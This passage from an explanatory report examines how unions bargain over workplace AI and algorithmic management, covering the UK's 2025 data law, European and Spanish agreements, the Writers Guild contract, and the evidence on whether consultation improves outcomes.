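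In her evidence, Towers also warned that looser rules on international data transfers could leave workers knowing little about what happened to their data. She did not want trade deals to restrict access to the source code of software from abroad.

### What the 2025 Act changed

The bill fell when the government called the 2024 general election. Labour's replacement bill became the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), Labour dropped the "vexatious or excessive" test and the changes to impact assessments, but kept the looser rules on automated decisions.

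The TUC therefore got what it wanted on the two rights Towers had called crucial, though perhaps not because of its arguments about consultation. Stephenson Harwood attributes many of the differences between the two bills to the government's wish to keep the EU's approval for data to flow freely to Britain. The TUC had also raised the risk of losing that approval in its briefing for MPs.

All of the Act's data protection provisions were in force by 19 June 2026, according to the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, in ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025). A rep using the TUC's 2022 guide needs to allow for these changes:

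| Right in the 2022 guide | Position since the 2025 Act |
|---|---|
| Lawful grounds for using data (Article 6) | Employers have a new ground, "recognised legitimate interests", for purposes such as preventing crime. |
| Access to personal data (Article 15) | The right remains. Employers need only make reasonable and proportionate searches, and can pause the deadline while they wait for details they need from the worker. |
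| Protection from fully automated decisions (Article 22) | Articles 22A to 22D replace it. Most such decisions are now lawful if the employer provides safeguards. |
| Consultation on impact assessments (Article 35) | The duty to seek workers' views where appropriate remains. |

The change to Article 22 matters most for algorithmic management. Previously, employers could automate a significant decision, such as a dismissal, only if a contract made this necessary, the law authorised it or the worker explicitly consented. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, they can usually automate such decisions if they tell the worker about the decision and let the worker make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use special category data.

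The Act may help some workers by defining a fully automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". Under this definition, an employer should not be able to avoid the safeguards by having a manager approve every recommendation without looking at it. But ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, so a union would be wise to put its own definition in the collective agreement, covering the manager's access to the data and power to reject the result.

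### Just Eat, BT and Northumbrian Water

Some unions have negotiated for more information than British law provides. On 17 December 2021 Spain's two largest union confederations, CCOO and UGT, reached an agreement with the delivery company Just Eat. According to the extracts in the TUC's guide, the company must tell workers' representatives about algorithms it uses for decisions that may affect working conditions or access to jobs. The information includes the data, the parameters and the rules for organising work, such as how the system treats a courier's type of contract, contracted hours and preferred times.

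A joint algorithm commission receives this information and hears about any substantial changes. Its members can ask the person who supervises an algorithm to appear before them. The company must also tell workers whether they are talking to a chatbot or a person, and cannot use a chatbot conversation to discipline anyone.

The right to question a named person is particularly useful, because a written list of parameters rarely explains why the company chose them. However, the quoted clauses give the commission no power to block a change, and they require the company to report changes only after making them. The unions also had the support of Spanish legislation from earlier in 2021, which gave workers' representatives a right to know the rules and parameters of algorithms that affect working conditions.

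The Just Eat clause is broader than one in Spain's March 2021 banking agreement, which the TUC also quotes. The banks have to explain their systems only when those systems make staffing decisions "without human intervention", so a bank could avoid the duty by having a manager sign off each decision. Just Eat's duty applies whether or not a human is involved.

The data rights sub-committee at BT lets Prospect build expertise between negotiations. The TUC calls the assurances that came out of it "useful" but doesn't quote them, so it is hard to judge how strict they are.

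In 2019, after negotiations with unions, Northumbrian Water's drivers agreed to a telematics system, which monitors vehicles, in return for access to their own location and tracking records. A driver facing an accusation can now check the record, but drivers would have to pool their records to look for a pattern.

### A union right to data

Towers wanted the law to make that kind of pooling possible. She told the Commons committee that workers should have the same right to their data as their employer, and should be able to combine it to look for discrimination or unequal pay. "Data is about control; data is about influence," she said. She also wanted unions to be able to act for workers collectively in data protection matters.

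The TUC's 2024 model AI bill would make this idea a legal right, and the TUC's *Data intermediaries* (2025) reproduces the provision. A union could request all the data about its members that an employer uses, or proposes to use, for AI decisions. The request could go back up to 52 weeks, and the employer would have two months to respond. The data would be anonymous unless members agreed otherwise in writing, and any member could opt out. If the employer failed to comply, the union could go to an employment tribunal, where the employer would have to prove that providing the data was not reasonably practicable.

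The clause doesn't limit the right to recognised unions, so it might help in workplaces such as Amazon's Coventry warehouse. But it covers only members' data, so the union couldn't compare members with non-members to see whether the employer treats them differently. Where few workers belong to the union, members' records may also not represent the workforce. Protecting anonymity is difficult too, because the union needs to know each person's sex to find a gender pay gap, and in a team with one woman that identifies her.

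The data would also show what a system did, but not necessarily why. Other parts of the model bill address this. According to the law firm CMS's *Is the UK’s “pro-innovation” approach to AI regulation sustainable?*, employers would have to keep records of the AI systems they use for high-risk decisions and, on request, give a personalised explanation of a decision that harms someone.

Parliament has not adopted the union data right, and the TUC called the 2025 Act a missed opportunity to do so. For now, a British union that wants its members' data in bulk has to negotiate for it.

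### Trade secrets, liability and opaque models

Employers have a reasonable concern about trade secrets. A supplier may have spent years refining its software, and a competitor could learn a lot from the weights. Workers who knew exactly how a fraud detector operated could evade it. The 1992 Act gives some protection to information that a supplier shared in confidence. An employer that claims disclosure would cause substantial injury has to prove it. Acas gives losing customers to competitors as an example of such injury.

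Much of what the TUC tells reps to request is less sensitive than source code. A union can learn a system's purpose, data sources and error rates without seeing the code. An independent expert could examine the weights under a confidentiality agreement and report only whether they are fair. The TUC also suggests negotiating for transparency to take priority over intellectual property in certain circumstances. The employer can promise this only if its contract with the supplier allows it.

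Unions would take on risks by holding workers' data. The TUC warned in its 2022 guide that they may take on extra duties under data protection law. A list of union members is already special category data, and a leak that combined it with members' movements or performance ratings could do serious harm. In 2025 the TUC reported that unions lacked funding for this work, and that non-profit bodies lacked guidance on how to hold data while minimising their liability. A specialist organisation can take on some of the burden. Worker Info Exchange, for instance, makes access requests on workers' behalf and combines the results. A union that only wants to check pay by sex or ethnicity could ask the employer for totals and avoid holding individual records.

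Systems are hardest to negotiate over when the employer cannot explain them either. Colclough observes that managers often do not know how their own systems work. Towers told MPs that employers should not use technology that operates in ways people do not understand. Applied strictly, that would rule out most modern AI, including tools that workers like. The legal report behind the TUC's red lines is more practical, because it requires explanations only for important, high-risk decisions.

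Even that may be difficult with a large language model. A model that a manager uses to rank appraisals has billions of internal values, and none of them is a weight for "accuracy" that a rep could ask to change. The model will generate an explanation of its ranking if someone asks for one, but the explanation may not reflect how it produced the ranking.

A union can still negotiate over how such a model behaves. It could ask the employer to run the same appraisals through the model with only the names or sexes changed, check whether the rankings change, and repeat the test after each update. It could also bargain over how the employer uses the rankings, for example by seeking a ban on dismissals or pay cuts based on a ranking no one can explain.

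## The international work of unions on AI agreements

Employers in different countries often buy the same software, so a clause that a union wins in one country may be useful to a union in another. International union bodies help national unions share clauses and lobby for laws that would strengthen their position. They negotiate few binding terms themselves, because most pay and conditions depend on national or workplace negotiations.

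### What the ETUC and TUAC can do

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) represents national union federations, including the TUC, at European level. The EU treaties allow it to negotiate agreements with European employers' organisations. The two sides can leave their national members to carry out an agreement, or ask the European Commission to propose it to member states' governments as EU law. The Commission can refuse, as it did with a 2015 agreement between unions and employers in central government on informing and consulting staff. The EU's Court of Justice upheld that refusal in 2021.

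The Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC) presents unions' views to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. TUAC has no employer to bargain with, and most of what the OECD issues on AI is advice to governments. At the OECD's 2025 ministerial meeting, TUAC (2025) held a roundtable with the business lobby Business at OECD and called for governments and employers to involve workers and unions in decisions about technology. A government could accept that advice and still leave most workers without anyone to negotiate for them. According to the OECD, the share of workers covered by a collective agreement in its member countries fell from 47 per cent in 1985 to 33.6 per cent in 2024.

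Towers contributed to this international work as a speaker representing the TUC. The OECD's *Full conference programme* (2022) lists her on a panel about the future of AI on 24 February 2022, with a vice-president of the European Parliament and Microsoft's director of technology policy. According to the OECD's *Conference Agenda* (2024), she joined a session on 13 December 2024 on whether AI makes firms and workers more productive, with speakers who included an IBM executive and a US Census Bureau economist.

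### The 2020 European framework agreement

In June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, the ETUC and three European employers' organisations signed a framework agreement on digitalisation (European Social Partners, 2020). They had finished negotiating it in March, according to the ETUC's *European Social Partners Framework Agreement on Digitalisation Interpretation Guide* (2022). The agreement covers digital skills and job security, connecting to and disconnecting from work, AI, and surveillance.

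Its main principle on AI is that humans should remain in control. Systems should be safe, fair and transparent. If an employer uses AI in recruitment, appraisal or dismissal, it should tell people so, and a worker can ask for human intervention or contest the decision.

The agreement also sets out what OECD Global Deal, a partnership that promotes dialogue between employers and unions, describes as a circular process managed by both sides. If a supermarket chain were considering shift-scheduling software, for example, managers and worker representatives would first explore the subject together and map how the software might affect skills, hours, health and working relations. They would then agree a strategy, adopt measures and review the results, which might lead them to start the process again.

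This gives the two sides an agenda but leaves them to decide the limits. A union that wants a ban on shift changes at less than a week's notice still has to get the supermarket to agree. UNI Europa, the European federation of service workers' unions, notes in *European Social Partner Framework Agreement on Digitalisation* that the agreement does safeguard existing collective agreements and more favourable terms.

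The signatories chose to carry out the agreement through their national members, who had three years to implement it. Progress under the agreement did not have to involve AI. For example, Austria's entry in the signatories' first joint report, *Implementation of the ETUC/BusinessEurope/SMEunited/SGI Europe Framework agreement on Digitalisation* (2021), features a new law on working from home. Unions and employers had helped to negotiate the law, which requires a written agreement between employer and employee but sets no limits on algorithmic management.

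Some sectors have addressed their own problems in more detail. TUNED and EUPAE's *Framework agreement digitalisation* (2022), which unions and employers negotiated for central government, has sections on AI, data protection, outsourcing and job protection. In May 2024 UNI Europa and European employers' bodies in banking signed a joint declaration on AI and employment. They agreed that decisions about employees should not be based solely on automated processing, that monitoring should be limited and proportionate, and that banks should train staff for changes in their work.

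A bank employee cannot sue over the declaration, but it is useful to national unions. They can remind a bank that its industry has accepted these principles and ask for a clause that applies them to, for example, the software that scores customer calls.

### The campaign for an EU law

The ETUC now wants binding rules as well. Tea Jarc, its confederal secretary, told Desmarais (2025), in *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI*, that employers often introduce new algorithms without informing unions, and that many unions lack the expertise to negotiate over them. She described enforcement as "very low" even where a collective agreement exists, because it often depends on individual workers asking managers how they are being monitored. Jarc wants the law to let unions themselves intervene in these disputes.

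The EU's AI Act and its data protection law already apply at work. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, notes that the more specific safeguards in the EU's platform work directive cover only people who work through platforms. A food courier therefore has protections that a warehouse worker under a similar algorithm lacks. Employers' organisations say that existing law is sufficient and that more rules would add costs and confusion. There is some overlap, but neither the AI Act nor data protection law gives unions a general right to negotiate over a system.

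In December 2025 the European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) recommended legislation to the Commission, which alone can propose it. The Commission has included algorithmic management in its planned Quality Jobs Act. It must consult unions and employers twice before proposing the law, and the second consultation began on 20 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026). IndustriAll Europe, the federation of manufacturing unions, reports that the ETUC has asked for a separate directive on AI at work within the package.

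According to *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (Angene, 2026), the Commission still planned in late August 2026 to publish its proposal before the end of the year. It had not decided whether the package would be one directive or several, or whether every subject under consultation would lead to new rules. Parliament and member states' governments would then have to agree on a text. The process can take years. The Commission proposed the platform work directive in December 2021, and governments had until December 2026 to write it into national law. A directive on algorithmic management would not bind employers in Britain, which has left the EU, but the TUC could use it as a model.

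The ETUC has also proposed using public money to strengthen unions' position. Its *Europe must shape AI before it reshapes Europe’s jobs* says that companies receiving subsidies, public contracts or tax breaks should have to agree plans for workplace change with unions. Governments could attach this condition to a contract without waiting for workers to threaten a strike, but it would not cover firms that take no public support.

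### Sharing clauses between unions

Public Services International (PSI), a global federation of public service unions, runs a free online Digital Bargaining Hub. According to the OECD Global Deal, the hub organises advice and examples under eight themes and 28 sub-themes. UNI Europa's database collects agreements from service industries. Its research partner, the WageIndicator Foundation, sorts the clauses by subject and displays them on a searchable dashboard. WageIndicator's *Identifying Collective Bargaining Practices on AI in the European services sectors* describes a wider collection of more than 3,000 agreements from 75 countries that the project can draw on.

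A rep facing a new vehicle tracker could look up monitoring and find how other unions have restricted it. *Collective Bargaining Practices on AI and Algorithmic Management in European Services Sectors*, by Brunnerová, Ceccon and colleagues, describes two agreements that show the choices available. In Italy, two unions reached an agreement in 2018 with Partesa, a Heineken subsidiary, over an app that monitors how its drivers behave. In Britain, GMB's 2019 agreement with the delivery company Hermes dealt mostly with an algorithm's effect on pay. Hermes had to change its automated payment system so that couriers received at least the minimum wage, and bonuses promptly without having to claim them. The agreement also gave couriers a way to contest decisions made by the technology.

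The Hermes clause would be fairly easy to copy elsewhere, because a union can check a payslip against the minimum wage. The Partesa agreement is harder to copy. Italian law restricts monitoring equipment to certain purposes and generally requires a union's agreement, or official authorisation, before an employer installs it. A British rep who copied the wording would not gain the bargaining power that this law gives Italian unions. The Just Eat agreement is also harder to copy, because Spanish legislation supported it.

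Birte Dedden of UNI Europa says in WageIndicator's *Shaping the Future of Work* (2026) that recent Italian agreements name particular technologies, such as chatbots in contact centres, and set rules for each. Breaches of these rules are easier to recognise than breaches of a general promise to consult workers, but the rules also go out of date sooner. Negotiators can partly avoid this by combining detailed rules for the tools in use with the broad definition of technology that the TUC recommends.

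Money is a further obstacle. Jarc says that the Spanish and Danish unions with successful agreements could afford outside experts, but that most unions in the EU cannot. She proposes that unions share experts across borders. A database helps a small union find a clause, but the union may still need someone to assess whether the employer's software complies with it.

### The Writers Guild agreement

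In *The US actors and writers strikes over threat of AI*, Towers (July 2023) called the Hollywood strikes a "test case" for the role of AI across the world of work. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) settled that September. Towers told the Royal Academy of Engineering that the WGA's agreement was an "ideal example" of how bargaining could produce co-governance, and that it gave writers control over when AI is used in creative work.

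The agreement's main AI terms concern writers' pay, credit and choice of tools:

- A writer may use AI if the company consents, but the company cannot require it, as Fortune (2023) reported.
- AI output does not count as "literary material", so a writer does not have to share credit with a machine.
- A company must tell a writer if material it provides came from AI.
- The studios must meet the Guild at least twice a year to discuss their use of generative AI.

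If a studio generates a rough script with AI and hires a writer to improve it, the studio must disclose where the script came from and cannot treat it as an earlier writer's work in order to reduce the new writer's credit or pay. The agreement removes much of the financial reason for starting with AI but does not prohibit it. Towers therefore overstated the control that writers gained. They can refuse to use AI themselves but cannot veto a studio's use of it, and twice-yearly meetings are a modest form of co-governance. The agreement also set a minimum number of writers for many television series, which may protect jobs more directly than its AI terms do.

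The agreement also left open whether companies could train AI on writers' scripts. The Guild reserved its right to object, and later urged studios to "come off the sidelines" over AI companies' use of their work, as its magazine, Written By, reported. The contract lasted three years, so its AI terms came up for renegotiation in 2026, when AI could write much better scripts than in 2023. Short contracts suit a technology that changes this quickly, but the union must stay strong enough to defend its gains at each renegotiation.

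The Guild was unusually strong in 2023. According to Brookings, it represents about 11,500 writers and negotiates with all the major studios at once, through an association of more than 350 producers. A studio could not easily undercut its competitors by hiring cheaper writers elsewhere. The writers were on strike for 148 days, and Hollywood's actors joined them in July.

The studios also had their own reason to keep human writers. The US Copyright Office does not register material that a machine has generated without human authorship, so a studio relying on AI for a script might not be able to stop others from copying it. Call centre operators have no such worry about automated conversations, and they may also be able to move the work to another country during a strike.

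Most American workers could not attempt a similar fight. Nearly 90 per cent, about 130 million people, have no union representation, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). Most British employees have no collective agreement either, and British unions rarely negotiate for a whole industry as the Guild does.

The nearest British parallel, in the same industry, is a 2025 ballot by the performers' union Equity. It asked members in film and television whether they would refuse digital scanning on set, and the TUC reports that 99.6 per cent of those voting said yes. The ballot was indicative, so it tested opinion but did not authorise industrial action. Equity used it in talks with the producers' association, Pact.

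Some unions outside Hollywood have won AI terms too. At ABC News, another Writers Guild contract bars layoffs of current employees because of generative AI, CJR reports. Management must also give notice before introducing AI into newsroom work and negotiate over its effects. These terms are closer to what an ordinary office worker might want than the Hollywood terms, though a company cutting staff can usually blame its budget. More than three dozen American newsroom agreements mention AI, according to the NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*.

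In Pennsylvania, a local branch of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) negotiated AI protections for public employees. The case study by the non-profit Partnership on AI recommends broad agreements and "impact bargaining", in which a union negotiates over the effects of a management decision even if it cannot block the decision. British unions are often in a similarly weak position over new technology, so this may be a more useful precedent for them than Hollywood. But American public employees are much more likely to be unionised than private-sector workers, so the Pennsylvania case is a poor guide to what a weakly organised workforce could win.

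### How common AI agreements are

The best-known European figures come from a survey by Brunnerová and colleagues for UNI Europa and the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. UNI Europa released the results in March 2024 (UNI Europa, 2024), but Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, dates the report to December 2024.

Between May and September 2023, 148 trade unionists in 32 countries responded to the survey. Only 90 answered the questions about AI bargaining. Of these, 20 per cent (about 18 people) said that their organisation or sector had an agreement covering AI, 69 per cent said it did not and 11 per cent did not know. Unions interested in AI were probably more likely to reply, which would make agreements look more common than they were.

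In answer to a separate question, 42 per cent of the same 90 said they were bargaining over AI in some form, and some of these may already have had an agreement. The subjects they had reached were mostly the easier ones. The survey asked about several rights that Towers and the TUC recommend:

| Union right | Already bargaining over it | Want to bargain over it |
|---|---|---|
| Involvement in data protection impact assessments | 33% | 48% |
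| Information and consultation on the use of AI | 31% | 52% |
| Advice from an outside data expert | 19% | 60% |
| Overturning an automated decision | 13% | 68% |

Unions were much more likely to be negotiating for information than for the power to reverse a decision. Employers may resist giving unions this power more strongly, or unions may need information before they can make a credible case for it. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

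The researchers also analysed 31 agreements, chosen because they mentioned AI or algorithmic management. Most referred to technology only in general terms. This sample can show which terms unions have got into agreements, but not what proportion of all agreements contain them.

Newer counts have the same limitation. In October 2025 Desmarais reported UNI Europa's figure of 23 agreements that mention algorithmic management. Early in 2026 the TUC directed reps to two collections together containing hundreds of agreements from around the world. The first number is smaller mainly because UNI Europa counted a narrower category, so the difference does not show a sudden increase in agreements.

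Even so, Dedden says the second round of research, in 2025, found many more agreements with AI clauses, especially in Spain and Italy. She attributes the Spanish increase to a national framework that called for new agreements to address AI or digitalisation. In much of central and eastern Europe, unions preoccupied with strikes or their own survival had less time for AI. The growth may therefore be widening the gap between workers with strong unions and other workers.

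The number of workplaces that need an agreement depends on which tools are counted. A study for the European Commission found that about a quarter of European workplaces use algorithms or AI for decisions that managers traditionally made, while the OECD found that eight in ten companies use some automated tool to manage staff. By either measure, the technology has spread well beyond the workplaces covered by the few hundred agreements that unions have collected.

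### Whether consultation improves results

In her July 2023 article, Towers cited the OECD's support for collective bargaining over AI. In 2022, the OECD had surveyed 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in manufacturing and finance across seven countries, including Britain. Workers who used AI were more likely to say it had improved their performance and working conditions if their employer consulted workers or their representatives about new technology.

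This is encouraging for Towers, but consultation may not have caused the difference. An invented example with 100 well-run firms and 100 badly run ones shows why. AI works well for staff in 75 per cent of the well-run firms and 25 per cent of the badly run ones, whether or not they consult anyone. If 80 of the well-run firms consult and only 20 of the badly run ones do, AI will work well in 65 per cent of the firms that consult and 35 per cent of those that do not. A survey would show a 30-percentage-point gap even though consultation had no effect.

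The survey method could also account for part of the gap. The same workers reported whether their employer consulted and how AI had affected them, so people who liked their employer may have answered both questions more favourably. Employers may also be more likely to consult about tools they expect staff to welcome. And a survey of people using AI at work misses anyone who lost their job when their employer introduced it.

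Later research has mostly added examples rather than solved this problem. Representatives of the Pennsylvania government told Partnership on AI that involving workers as experts in AI policy improved results for staff, the organisation and the public. Their view carries some weight because they were the employer, but Partnership on AI chose the case as an example of success. UNI Europa's second study collected clauses and unions' experiences, which cannot show how the same workplaces would have fared without an agreement.

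An employer with many similar sites could provide better evidence by introducing the same system at all of them, but consulting staff first at a randomly chosen half. Researchers could then compare injuries, pay, errors and resignations as well as opinions. Because an employer can consult staff and then ignore them, a test of Towers's proposal would also need some of the sites that consulted staff to have an agreement letting the union demand changes or reject the system.
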